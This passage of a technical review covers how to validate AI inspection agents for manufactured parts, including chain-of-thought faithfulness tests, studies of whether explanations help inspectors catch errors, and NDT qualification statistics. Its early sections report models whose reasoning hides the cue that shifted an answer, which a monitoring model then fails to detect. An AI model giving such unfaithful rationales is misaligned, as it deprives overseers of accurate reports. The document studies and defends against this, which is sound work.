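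In those tests, a second model reads Astra's chain of thought and tries to detect, for example, whether an added hint influenced the answer. The second model did worse with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter chains of thought that leave out or weaken the relevant evidence, and sometimes contain almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when the reasoning was longer.

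In a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion", the added cue still shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Yet Astra's final answers to the same set mentioned the cue more often than Sol's did. Because the reasoning became less informative while the final answers became more so, an evaluator has to test the text that operators will read. A factory that upgrades its model also can't assume the old disclosure rate still applies.

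OpenAI leaves out a hint test when fewer than 10% of its cases show a detectable effect. Inspection evaluators could use a similar rule, because how often an agent discloses a cue means little when the cue hardly influences its verdict.

Some researchers doubt that hint tests measure faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that a model may mention a hint that had no influence. For example, an inspector's note might prompt an agent to recheck the inner-race frequency and find a real peak there. The peak would then be a true reason for the new verdict, and an explanation that left out the note would be incomplete. The paper's experiments used three small models, but the argument doesn't depend on their size.

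*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes instead that an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. It reports that models' explanations do help observers make these predictions. In the bearing example, an engineer who had read the agent's reports would expect the verdict to change with the spectrum, and would be wrong in at least 45 of 50 cases. The prediction test would therefore detect this agent's unfaithful explanations without any hint.

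### Errors planted in the reasoning

*Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) describes a test of whether each reasoning step affects the final answer. A language model rewrites one intermediate step to say something different. The step counts as faithful if the final answer changes and unfaithful otherwise. The score for a question is the share of its steps that are faithful.

This rule penalises an agent for catching mistakes. Suppose an evaluator inserts "the peak matches the inner-race frequency", and the agent rechecks the spectrum, sees that 80 Hz is the outer-race value and keeps its verdict. The rule would count the step as unfaithful, although the agent used its evidence correctly. A step may also have no effect on the verdict because another step supports the same conclusion. The evaluator needs to read what the agent writes after the error and record corrected errors separately from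 ignored ones.

An agent's conclusion can also depart from its reasoning when nobody has altered that reasoning. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested detected a conflict and still adopted the corrupted result, even though some of their reasoning traces contained the correct answer.

When the planted error is in a tool's output, the evaluator has to know that the agent used that output. *SSCBench* (2026), a benchmark for such tests, introduces a fault only if the agent has already solved the same task without it. Its main analysis covers runs in which the agent later used something that depended on the faulty value, and it reports the other runs separately. Without these rules, an agent that never opened an altered spectrum would appear to have resisted the error.

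### When a verified record is enough

A quality manager could object that a factory doesn't need to know what drove the model's decision, only whether the part meets its requirement. If software has verified every value in the evidence record, the record may justify the decision however the model reached it. Nguyen and colleagues' system fits this view fairly well because software controls its record.

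The objection holds when the record alone is enough to determine the verdict. If a shaft may measure at most 20.02 mm and a reliable gauge gives 20.05 mm, the shaft fails. The agent might have rejected it because of its batch number, but the rejection would still be correct, and anyone could confirm it from the record. Software could also apply the limit directly and leave the model to write the report. The stated reason would then be the real one, because the software rejected the shaft for exceeding the limit.

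Besides being copied accurately, the measurement must reflect the condition of the part, which the loose clamp in the bracket example prevented. The record must also contain every measurement the decision needs. An agent that chooses its own tools can record only correct values and still skip the one test that would have revealed the crack.

Many diagnoses don't meet these conditions. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, the measurements can conflict, and the language model interprets them together. Two competent engineers might read the same record and name different faults. The record then shows what evidence the model had, but the decision also depends on how the model weighed it.

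A factory can check whether it needs faithful explanations to accept or reject parts by giving engineers a sample of records without the agent's verdicts or explanations. If the engineers consistently reach the same verdicts by applying the written limits, the factory probably doesn't need faithful explanations for those parts. It would still need them if engineers use the agent's reasons to adjust a machine, change a threshold or predict how the agent will handle a new product.

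## Whether explanations help inspectors catch errors

Most of these systems leave doubtful cases to an inspector. This safeguard works only if the inspector rejects the agent's wrong verdicts, so an explanation should help inspectors spot errors rather than only make them more confident.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Either can let a defect through. An inspector who passes a cracked bracket is over-relying if the agent accepted it and under-relying if the agent rejected it.

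Some papers on explanations for inspectors don't test how the explanations affect inspectors' work. Ahangar and colleagues present their heat maps as a way to build trust but put studies of operators outside the scope of their work. *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection* (Aharari, 2026) recommends measuring missed defects, response times and trust, but reports no trial.

### Confidence without new evidence

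The engineers who rated Chen and colleagues' tool-wear reports each had more than ten years' experience. They scored three reports on each of 100 cases from 1 to 5:

| Measure | Basic template | Enhanced template | Language model | Share of the gain the enhanced template recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 3.12 | 3.82 | 4.03 | 77% |
| Overall quality | 3.06 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 59% |
| Clarity | 3.18 | 3.77 | 4.16 | 60% |
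| Decision confidence | 2.98 | 3.58 | 3.92 | 64% |

Decision confidence measured how confident the engineer would be in deciding whether to replace the tool. It was almost a full point higher for the language model's reports than for the basic template's, although all three reports on a case contained the same facts.

These ratings can't be used to distinguish extra confidence in correct labels, which is useful, from extra confidence in wrong labels, which is dangerous. The engineers didn't know the true wear state, and the study didn't measure whether they could tell a wrong label from a right one. Wrong labels were also rare, since the classifier made 10 errors in 920 test predictions. At that rate, 100 cases would contain about one. A better test would include many wrong labels and check whether confidence falls on those cases.

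### Circuit boards with and without heat maps

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) measured inspectors' errors. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers each had 35 minutes to inspect photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. A program scored each board from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless), and a score below 90 suggested a defect. Every worker saw the score and a photograph of a faultless board. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of the suspected defect.

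| Result | Program alone | Workers with score only | Workers with score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defects found | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct scores followed | Not applicable | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong scores overruled | Not applicable | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Time per board | Not applicable | 5.01 s | 4.88 s |

The heat maps helped workers reject the program's wrong verdicts, but the published rates imply that it was wrong about only five boards, passing two defective ones and flagging three sound ones. The rates also imply that 22 workers saw only the score and 26 saw heat maps. The first group accepted about 15 of 110 wrong verdicts, and the second accepted about 4 of 130.

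Most of the improvement came instead from workers overruling fewer correct verdicts. Workers who saw only the score overruled about 13 each on average, compared with about 3 for workers with heat maps. The score-only group missed about 111 defects in total. At most 15 of these were on boards that the program had passed. The other defects, at least 96, were on boards that the program had flagged but workers approved anyway. The heat maps therefore prevented missed defects mainly by reducing under-reliance on the program. Even with heat maps, workers found no more defects than the program did alone.

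In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heat maps again raised balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%, and the radiologists followed correct scores more often. But they overruled 50.8% of wrong scores when they had a heat map and 57.7% when they didn't. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that heat maps generally help people reject wrong scores.

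One possible reason for the contrast is that the factory workers could compare the marked area with the photograph of a faultless board, while the radiologists had no image of the same patient without a lesion. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that explanations reduce blind acceptance of wrong suggestions only when they make checking a suggestion easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. However, Senoner and colleagues didn't test the reference photograph separately, and the X-ray program was also less accurate.

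The factory result has limits too. All the workers saw the same five errors, and they might have done worse with other errors, such as a heat map that convincingly highlighted a harmless shadow. Defects were also more common than in normal work. The main analysis excluded six workers who ran out of time and two who approved every board, although reviewers who approve everything are the ones a factory should worry about most. Senoner and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they included all eight.

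### Adding text to the picture

A heat map shows an inspector where to look, while a written explanation also gives an argument for the verdict. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, added text from GPT-5.6 Sol to seven charts and images that explained AI predictions, including a circuit-board heat map from the Siemens study. They showed each one with and without the text to 128 people recruited online.

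On five-point scales, the text raised participants' rating of their own understanding by 0.35 and their trust in the prediction by 0.26. The heat map raised the understanding rating the most, by 0.53. But participants only rated the statement "I understand how the model works", and the researchers didn't test whether they understood it. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have created an illusion of understanding, and they call for tests of error detection.

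The wording of the heat-map text may also have contributed to the higher trust. It included the claim that heat maps had raised inspectors' defect detection from 82.0% to 93.0%. That claim is not about the board in the picture, so it could make any verdict seem more credible, including a wrong one.

In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for visual defects in video games with help from a model that described the images. Their accuracy fell significantly when the model gave a wrong description or misclassified a defect. Detailed background knowledge about the task offset some of this loss, which suggests that inspectors may need reference material as well as the agent's report.

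Experience may protect people less against an AI's written reasoning than against a label alone. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutoring decisions made by tutors and by members of the public. When the AI gave only a wrong label, the tutors made the wrong decision in 66.0% of cases and the public in 75.5%. When it gave written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly, although the study could have missed a modest difference.

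Written explanations can also draw attention away from the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 online workers to judge an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. The workers could open the two documents behind each verdict, but used them less often when they had a written explanation. They still relied on the documents when an explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. In a factory, an explanation that seems complete but isn't would be more dangerous than one that looks flawed, because nothing in it would prompt the inspector to look at the measurements.

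Showing only the evidence may be safer than other displays. In a fact-checking experiment described in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), doing so significantly raised people's accuracy when the model's judgement was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Other displays helped most when the model was right and hurt most when it was wrong, so overall accuracy didn't improve.

Some studies find that people largely resist wrong advice. Reviewers of court judgments in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by accepting its errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI help raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance.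 Average gains like these are less reassuring in inspection, where one missed crack can matter more than many avoided false rejects.

An incorrect explanation can do harm even when the AI's verdict is correct. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people classified buildings by architectural style with help from an AI. Incorrect written explanations lowered their accuracy both during the task and when they later worked alone. An inspector who repeatedly reads the false claim that a crack raises a casting's pitch might likewise start listening for the wrong sound.

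### Fewer looks at the part

Catching an error usually requires looking at the part, and automation can reduce how often people do so. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) reports on a robot inspection cell at a factory that makes kitchen-appliance panels. The time per check fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and operators looked at the component 82% less often. These figures show a reduced workload, but they don't show whether operators would still notice a wrong verdict. Several operators were wary of leaving quality decisions to the AI.

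Aharari proposes to save operators' attention by adjusting how much the screen shows. The operator would see only the verdict and a few basic figures when confidence is above about 0.90. The full evidence would appear automatically when confidence is below about 0.60, or below 0.90 if an error would have severe consequences.

The weakness of this rule is that operators would see the least evidence when the system is confidently wrong, even on a safety-critical part. In Chen and colleagues' main data, the review flag caught 9 of the 10 wrong labels, and the one it missed had high confidence. An operator could still open the evidence, but nothing on the screen would prompt them to.

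### A trial with planted errors

A trial with inspectors could adapt a method from software research. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked with an AI agent on tasks with a silent defect, a blatant defect or no defect. They resolved the silent defects in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. People with more experience of AI agents did no better.

To test this in inspection, researchers would need parts whose true condition they had established independently, for example by X-ray tomography. Working inspectors would review an agent's verdicts on these parts, some of them deliberately wrong. One group would see only the verdict, and a second would also see the evidence record. A third would see the verdict, the record and a sound explanation, and a fourth would see the same material with an unsound explanation instead. Including a group with no explanation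 is essential, because comparing sound and unsound explanations can't show whether either is better than none.

Each group of participants should see only one kind of explanation. Senoner and colleagues suggest that an earlier study found a smaller benefit (1.5 percentage points) partly because its participants also saw deliberately biased explanations and may have lost trust in the AI.

A sound explanation can accompany a wrong verdict if it accurately describes the evidence and its limits. These invented sentences continue the example of the cast brackets that ring at about 5,000 Hz when intact:

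| Agent's verdict on a cracked bracket | Sound explanation | Unsound explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reject (right) | "It rings at 4,810 Hz, and an intact bracket in the same clamp rings at 5,000 Hz. A crack lowers the pitch by reducing stiffness." | "It rings at 4,810 Hz because a crack makes the bracket heavier." |
| Accept (wrong) | "It rings at 4,990 Hz, which is normal, but a small crack might not change the pitch." | "It rings at 4,990 Hz, so it has no cracks." |

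The inspectors should have no more time than they get on the line, which was about ten seconds per board in the Siemens experiment. With unlimited time, they could examine every part thoroughly and might not need the explanation.

Wrong verdicts should be about as common in the test as in the inspectors' real work, since people probably check harder when they expect errors. That rate depends on which cases reach a person. In the milling study's main data, about 1% of all labels were wrong, but 9 of the 40 flagged labels were. In the NASA data, 24 of the 45 flagged labels were wrong.

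The main outcome would be the share of defective parts accepted by the agent that the inspector also accepts. The researchers should also count the defective parts that the agent rejects but the inspector passes, since these cases accounted for most of the missed defects at Siemens. They should record false rejects too, because an inspector who rejects every part would miss no defects. Confidence ratings after each decision would show whether explanations raise inspectors' confidence on wrong verdicts as much as on right ones.

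Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose inspectors who see only the evidence record accept 30% of the agent's missed defects, and a useful explanation would cut this to 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of decisions needed in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80] / (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 290

This formula treats every decision as independent, but a careless inspector will tend to miss several defects. If each inspector sees eight of these parts and the correlation between their decisions is 0.1, the number of decisions needed per group rises by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, to about 494. This requires 62 inspectors per group, or 248 for all four. The entire available shift at the Siemens factory was 56 people, so several factories would have to take part.

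A smaller first trial with 124 inspectors could compare the evidence record alone with the record plus the agent's real explanations. If the explanations did not reduce missed defects, the factory could leave them off the review screen and give inspectors the measurements. The full trial would also show whether inspectors use the physical content of an explanation. If they missed as many defects with sound explanations as with unsound ones, improving the physics in the explanations would not by itself make human review safer.

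## Validating an agent before it decides on parts

Inspectors who review an agent's verdicts will miss some of its errors, so a factory needs to measure the agent's errors before it decides on real parts. Industry already has a procedure for this, called qualification, which comes from non-destructive testing (NDT). In NDT, inspectors check parts for flaws without damaging them, for example with ultrasound or X-rays.

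The *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), describes the procedure for nuclear power plants. ENIQ considers the same principles equally valid for manufacturing inspection. It advises companies to consider qualification when a poor inspection could have serious consequences for safety or cost, when the inspection is difficult, or when the technique is new. An agent that inspects safety-critical parts meets at least the first and third conditions.

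### How inspectors qualify a method

Qualification starts by specifying the component, the types and sizes of flaw to find, and the performance required. The developers then write a technical justification, which collects the evidence that the inspection works: physical reasoning, computer models, laboratory results and field experience. An independent panel, the qualification body, assesses this evidence and decides which practical trials to add.

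The trials use test pieces with known flaws, including those experts judge hardest to find. In an open trial, the inspectors can know about the flaws and must explain their results to the panel in detail. In a blind trial, they inspect the pieces without knowing about the flaws.

Test pieces can contain only a small fraction of the flaws that might occur, so engineers use physical reasoning to cover the rest. If they know why a tilted crack reflects little sound, success on the most tilted cracks supports a claim about easier ones. This reasoning helps less with a trained model. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) says the justification for qualifying such a model is likely to depend more on experiments. It also warns that the worst case for a model may be a flaw type that was rare in its training data, even if a person would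 find it easily. A trained model may therefore need more test flaws than a conventional method, and an agent adds a language model whose mistakes are even harder to predict from physics.

The same guidance recommends replacing the separate open and blind trials with one blind trial, so that the trial data stay independent of the model's development. This protects well against overfitting, but it removes the stage at which inspectors had to explain their results. An agent can write explanations, so evaluators could restore that stage by asking for its reasons after the blind trial and before anyone reveals the flaws. ENIQ already suggests this order for human teams.

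### Probability of detection

The chance of finding a flaw usually rises with its size. To measure this, testers inspect flaws of many sizes, record each as a hit or a miss, and fit a probability-of-detection (POD) curve. One common form is:

POD(a) = 1 / (1 + (a₅₀ / a)^b)

Here a is the flaw size, a₅₀ is the size at which the inspection finds half of the flaws, and b sets how steeply the curve rises. In an invented example with a₅₀ = 1 mm and b = 4, the inspection finds 6% of 0.5 mm flaws, 90% of 1.73 mm flaws and 94% of 2 mm flaws.

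A trial with few flaws leaves the curve uncertain, so engineers add a safety margin. A common requirement, especially in aerospace, is 90% detection at 95% confidence. In the example, the crack size that meets this requirement might be 2.1 mm instead of 1.73 mm. Engineers planning how long a part may stay in service can then assume that the inspection missed a crack of up to 2.1 mm, and calculate how long it would take to become dangerous. This is why Lindgren, in *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics*, an article on work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, calls for statistical bounds on the performance of such techniques.

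A simpler test for a single flaw size is to find 29 flaws out of 29. An inspection with a true detection rate of 90% would pass with probability 0.9²⁹ = 0.047, and a worse inspection would pass less often. Because 0.047 is below 0.05, a perfect result gives 95% confidence that the rate is at least 90%. Finding 28 out of 28 is not enough, since 0.9²⁸ = 0.052.

Larger trials can allow some misses and give the same assurance:

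| Flaws in the trial | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 90% | If it is 95% | If it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 98% |

The smallest trial needs the fewest flaws, but it fails many good agents. An agent that finds 95% of flaws would fail it about three times in four. Testers have to set the number of flaws in advance, because adding more after each miss would give a weak agent several chances to pass.

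The 29 flaws must also be separate and close to the required size. Scanning one crack 29 times measures repeatability, and finding 29 large cracks gives little information about small ones. The trial also needs sound parts to measure false rejects. By the same arithmetic, accepting 59 out of 59 sound parts shows with 95% confidence that the false-reject rate is below 5%.

### How much 550 clean reports prove

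The calculation works for explanations as well. If evaluators find no error in n independent reports, the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Chen and colleagues found no content errors in 550 readable reports on milling cutters, but the true error rate could still be as high as 0.54% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit).

The true limit is looser because the reports were not independent. They cover only three cutters, and each record describes seven cutting passes, most of which also appear in neighbouring records. The 552 records were also drawn in three random samples of the same 918 passes, which should select only about 450 different ones.

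In the worst case, all the reports on one cutter would be right or wrong together, so the effective sample size would be three and the limit would be 63%. The effective sample size depends on the type of error. Copying mistakes depend mainly on the text of each record, so for them the 550 reports may be nearly independent. Whether a vibration feature is physically linked to wear depends on the cutter, the sensor and its mounting, so for that question the effective sample size is much closer to three.

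These are the sample sizes needed to rule out a given error rate at 95% confidence, if the evaluators find no errors:

| Error rate to rule out | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

### A validation sequence

The sequence below applies qualification practice to the ways inspection agents fail. The numbers are proposals, and a factory should tighten them where a missed defect could hurt someone.

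| Stage | Test | Proposed pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tools | Run each tool alone on known parts | Detectors find 29 of 29 flaws of the required size; calculations match reference values |
| 2. Strongest component | Compare the agent with its best tool on the same parts | The agent loses none of 59 defects that the tool finds and rejects no more sound parts |
| 3. Repeats | Run every part five times | A flaw counts as found only if all five runs find it |
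| 4. New conditions | Use unseen parts, sensors and operating conditions | The agent meets the criteria of stages 1 to 3 in each condition |
| 5. Faulty inputs | Remove, delay or corrupt tool outputs | The agent accepts no part in 299 trials |
| 6. Explanations | Check fidelity, grounding and faithfulness | No misquoted evidence in 299 reports; no false mechanism in 59; the verdict follows an edited signal in 29 of 29 cases |
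| 7. Silent running | Run the agent beside the existing inspection | It accepts no part with a confirmed defect; false rejects stay within an agreed limit |
| 8. Limited authority | Let it reject or refer parts, but not release them | The review flag catches 29 of 29 wrong verdicts |
| 9. Changes | Repeat the affected stages | The original criteria still hold |

Testing the tools without the agent makes later failures easier to trace. ENIQ recommends qualifying equipment and procedures separately from personnel for the same reason. If a detector finds a crack and the agent then accepts the casting, the fault lies in the agent.

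A factory needs to compare an agent with its strongest component because, as Kim's results showed, an agent can be less accurate than the classifier it consults. Which component is strongest can depend on the data. The network that Chen and colleagues selected did very well on familiar cutters, but on unseen ones a simpler random forest, using only the current pass, scored 58.79% against the network's 55.91%. The factory should therefore test the components on unseen parts to choose which one to compare with the agent.

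A rule that allows no lost defects will sometimes reject a useful agent. Suppose an agent finds ten defects that its best tool missed and loses five that the tool found. The agent misses fewer defects overall, but if it and the tool were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the agent would occur by chance about 15% of the time. A split of at least twelve to three would occur less than 2% of the time. A factory could accept an agent with a twelve-to-three result if the three lost defects were no more dangerous than the twelve it gained.

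### Repeats and new conditions

*DUCTILE* reports ten independent runs of an agent that processed load data for a structural analysis at an aerospace manufacturer. The input contained four deviations that would have broken a conventional script, but the results met criteria set by experts in every run. Ten successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, and all ten runs covered the same task. According to *DUCTILE*, engineers running any such test should fix and log the versions of the model, prompt and tools, along with the inputs, so that they can trace a difference between runs to its cause.

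Running the agent five times on each part shows whether its verdicts depend on luck. If each run has a 90% chance of finding a crack, all five will find it only 59% of the time. The criterion is deliberately strict because the agent would inspect each part only once in production.

To test an agent under new conditions, testers need to know which differences could change the result. ENIQ asks developers to list everything that could influence the result, identify the few "essential parameters" that significantly affect it, and state the range of each. The qualification is valid only within those ranges. For an agent, the list would include the material, the shape of the part, the sensor and its mounting, the operating speed, the language model, the prompt and the tool descriptions.

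Testers should hold back whole cutters, castings or production batches, since mixing passes from the same cutter across development and test data concealed poor performance on unseen cutters. This makes testing considerably more expensive. To claim with 95% confidence that an agent works on at least 90% of new cutters, a factory would have to test it on 29 cutters without a failure, and the main milling dataset has only three.

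A rise in false alarms can give an early warning that conditions have moved outside the qualified range. Most inspected areas are sound, so a detector has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a flaw. According to ENIQ's machine-learning guidance, declining performance is therefore expected to show up first as more false alarms. An agent could hide this signal if it filters the detector's alarms before anyone sees them, as the reflection step in the X-ray system does. The software should count the alarms before the language model reviews them.

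### Faulty inputs and a sealed trial

To test how an agent handles faulty inputs, a developer can replace a tool with a stand-in that times out, returns nothing or repeats the result for the previous part. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how to automate such tests. Their software records each step of a run and checks it against statements of what should have happened. They also replace the language model with a stand-in, known as a mock, that gives the same reply every time.

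Testers can have a mock model make the worst decision on purpose by replying "accept" for a part with no ultrasonic result. The test passes only if the surrounding software blocks the release. A pass shows that the fixed controls work, but not how often the real model would make that decision, so the factory also needs runs with the real model.

The agent must not have access to the correct answers during the trial. In their checklist for agent benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues recommend clearing leftover data between tasks and isolating agents from the correct results. An agent with access to files could otherwise get the answer from a folder named "cracked", or reuse the verdict on the previous part.

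Blind trials in NDT have similar protections. ENIQ advises testers to conceal identifying marks, keep the trial data on site, and take particular care with equipment that has an electronic memory. Using a language model hosted by an outside company conflicts with this advice because every request sends data off site. If the recordings later entered a model's training data, trials with the same test pieces would no longer be blind for that model. A factory could run the model on its own computers, or get the provider to agree not to keep the data or train on it.

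### Silent running

During silent running, the agent judges production parts but the inspectors don't see its verdicts. Hiding them is important because, as ENIQ warns in its guidance, even a model meant as an independent second check can influence the people it checks. ENIQ concludes that every use of such a model needs qualification.

Silent running can't replace trials on known flaws. If one part in 1,000 is defective, the agent would have to inspect about 29,000 parts to encounter 29 defects. Silent running is better suited to finding false rejects, slow responses and conditions the trials left out.

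When the agent and the inspector disagree, a more accurate method, such as X-ray tomography or cutting the part open, should settle the case. The factory also needs to use such a method on a random sample of the parts that both accepted, because they may have missed the same flaw. ENIQ similarly asks for field experience to be validated, if necessary by destructive examination, so that it doesn't rest on experts' impressions.

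### How well a review flag works

Once the agent has some authority, a review flag determines which verdicts a person checks. The tool-wear system's flag, which responds to low confidence or to disagreement between two classifiers, gave these results (the NASA data had only one classifier):

| Data | Flagged, label wrong | Flagged, label right | Unflagged, label wrong | Unflagged, label right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
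| Main milling data (920 predictions) | 9 | 31 | 1 | 879 |
| NASA data (146 predictions) | 24 | 21 | 1 | 100 |

On the main data, people would check 40 predictions, or 4.3%, and have the chance to correct nine of the ten errors, which is a good use of their time. But with only ten errors, this result is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 61%. For the NASA data the corresponding lower limit is 82%, but people would have to check 31% of the cases.

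To show with 95% confidence that the flag catches at least 90% of errors, testers would need to see it catch 29 out of 29. At the error rate on the main data, the system would make 29 errors in about 2,700 predictions. Testers could collect 29 errors sooner by including more difficult cases, provided they report those separately.

The second classifier seems to be worth its small overhead. The flag caught all three wrong labels among the 552 cases used to test the reports, two because the classifiers disagreed and one because confidence was low. The only error it missed on the main data was a high-confidence confusion of normal with severe wear. Chen and colleagues describe the 0.85 confidence threshold as exploratory and have not calibrated it.

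These flag results on the main data come from cutters that the classifiers had seen in training. On an unseen cutter, a classifier can be wrong with high confidence, and a second one trained on the same cutters may make the same mistake. The study reports no flag results for unseen cutters, on which the main classifier made far more errors. A factory should test the flag on unseen cutters before it accepts unflagged verdicts.

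The system does limit authority sensibly, because the flag can only make the recommended action more cautious and the language model can't change the flag. An inspection agent could start with a similar limit. It could reject parts or refer them to a person, while the existing inspection would still decide which parts to release. The factory could then let the agent release parts one family at a time, as each family meets the criteria.

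### A qualified system at a nuclear plant

The Swedish Qualification Centre has already qualified a machine learning system developed by the Finnish company Trueflaw and the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), according to PR Newswire's *Nuclear Industry First AI Powered Ultrasonic Inspection in Ringhals, Sweden* (2025). In June 2025, inspectors at Sweden's Ringhals nuclear power plant used the system to evaluate ultrasonic data from the penetrations in a reactor vessel's head, the openings through which components pass. ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing* describes this as the first such use in a qualified ultrasonic inspection.

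The developers worked in stages. EPRI completed field trials at two plants in 2022 and 2023, working with plant staff, inspection companies and a regulator. The model makes a first pass through the data and marks areas for an expert to review. EPRI Journal (2025) reports that the model marked about 3% of the data on average in the trials, even though the developers had tuned it to avoid missing flaws.

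This saves a lot of work, but it means that only the model checks the other 97%. If it fails to mark a crack, an analyst who studies only the marked areas cannot correct the error. For this arrangement, ENIQ's guidance requires the qualification to focus on whether the model detects and locates flaws.

Ringhals is a precedent only for the detector in an inspection agent, because the system there doesn't have to choose its own measurements or justify a verdict in words. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also sees detection models as close to passing the tests for this type of component, and notes that current research concentrates on assisting analysts, not on fully automated examination.

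Vishwesh and Böttger (2026) describe something closer to a full agent in *XAI-Enabled Inspection Agent for Automated Defect Detection and Intelligent Reporting*. Their system combines a detector for internal flaws, heat maps, a rule-based check and reports written by a small Llama 3 model. They align it with requirements that include ISO 9712, but that standard covers the certification of inspectors, so they would still need a trial on known flaws to show how many the software finds.

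### What to repeat after a change

A qualification applies to one version of the software. ENIQ's guidance requires developers to freeze a model before they qualify it. The Ringhals model is frozen, so it always gives the same output for the same data. Developers can train a second model on new inspection data, but nobody may use its results until it is part of a qualified revision.

Freezing an agent is harder. The provider of a hosted language model may change or withdraw it, and even a fixed version can give different answers to the same prompt. A factory that needs a stable agent should at least use a fixed version and refuse automatic upgrades. Keeping its own copy of an open model would give the factory more control.

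Under the ENIQ methodology, every technical change goes back to the qualification body, but purely editorial changes to a procedure need not. This distinction doesn't work well for prompts, because a new sentence that a person would regard as a clarification can change how readily the model accepts a classifier's label. The factory should therefore treat any change to the prompt as technical. It should do the same when an output field is renamed, since a field's name may have caused the misreading in the alloy example. ENIQ (2024), a review of how different countries handle changes, also lists software and equipment configuration among the things that may require an updated qualification.

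Retesting with stored recordings takes much less work than the first trial. A new detector would need to repeat stages 1 to 6, and a new prompt or language model would need to repeat stages 2 to 6. Either change would then need a shorter period of silent running. Researchers working for the NRC similarly ran two versions of a vendor's model, delivered in April and July 2025, on ultrasonic files from test pieces. An inspector certified at Level III, the highest level, checked every marked flaw against the known ones.

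The automated tests that Kohl and colleagues describe can run after every change to the surrounding software, but tests that replace the language model with a mock can't be used to validate a new model. Developers should also hold back part of the stored data for a final test, because they will gradually fit the agent to any recordings they retest on.

### What the rules ask for

The ENIQ documents are guidelines, not law. A qualification body's certificate doesn't approve an inspection; where the law requires approval, the regulator gives it, using the certificate as evidence. The machine-learning guidance dates from 2021, and SNETP's official list, *ENIQ reports*, still shows the first issue. The guidance concentrates on frozen models trained on labelled examples, so it fits an agent's detectors better than its language model.

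A guide from the standards organisation ASTM (2021) has a similar limit. It covers software that helps inspectors recognise defects, but only deterministic systems whose code and parameters stay fixed after qualification. An agent whose answers vary between identical runs would fall outside the guide's scope even if nobody retrained it.

How European product law treats software depends mostly on what the software does in a machine. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive, covers machines and their safety components. The AI Act's high-risk class includes some AI systems that act as safety components of regulated products. An agent that sorts finished castings would not normally be a safety component of the machine that made them, even though a missed crack could injure someone later. An agent that decides whether a damaged press can keep running might be one. The EU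 has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, so a manufacturer should check the current dates for both laws.

The same question arises in functional safety, the engineering of systems that must prevent harm when something fails. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report, offers guidance on using AI in such systems but sets no requirements. That guidance is relevant to the agent at the press but usually not to the one that sorts castings. Laws and standards for the finished product may still impose requirements on how the manufacturer inspects it.

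None of these rules includes a test for whether the reasons for an individual verdict are physically grounded. The AI Act comes closest by requiring that users of high-risk systems be able to interpret the output, but an explanation can be easy to interpret and still be physically wrong. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* lists explainability, validation and human oversight among the new considerations, and leaves responsibility for the outcome with qualified people.

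Requirements may become more specific. In September 2026, the British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing (BINDT) published the results of a workshop on what regulators, insurers and lawyers need before they can accept automated decisions. BINDT (2026) notes that deployment depends on their support and on how courts interpret the law. For now, a manufacturer that wants grounded explanations will have to require them in its own specification, with a pass criterion like the one in stage 6, before qualification begins.
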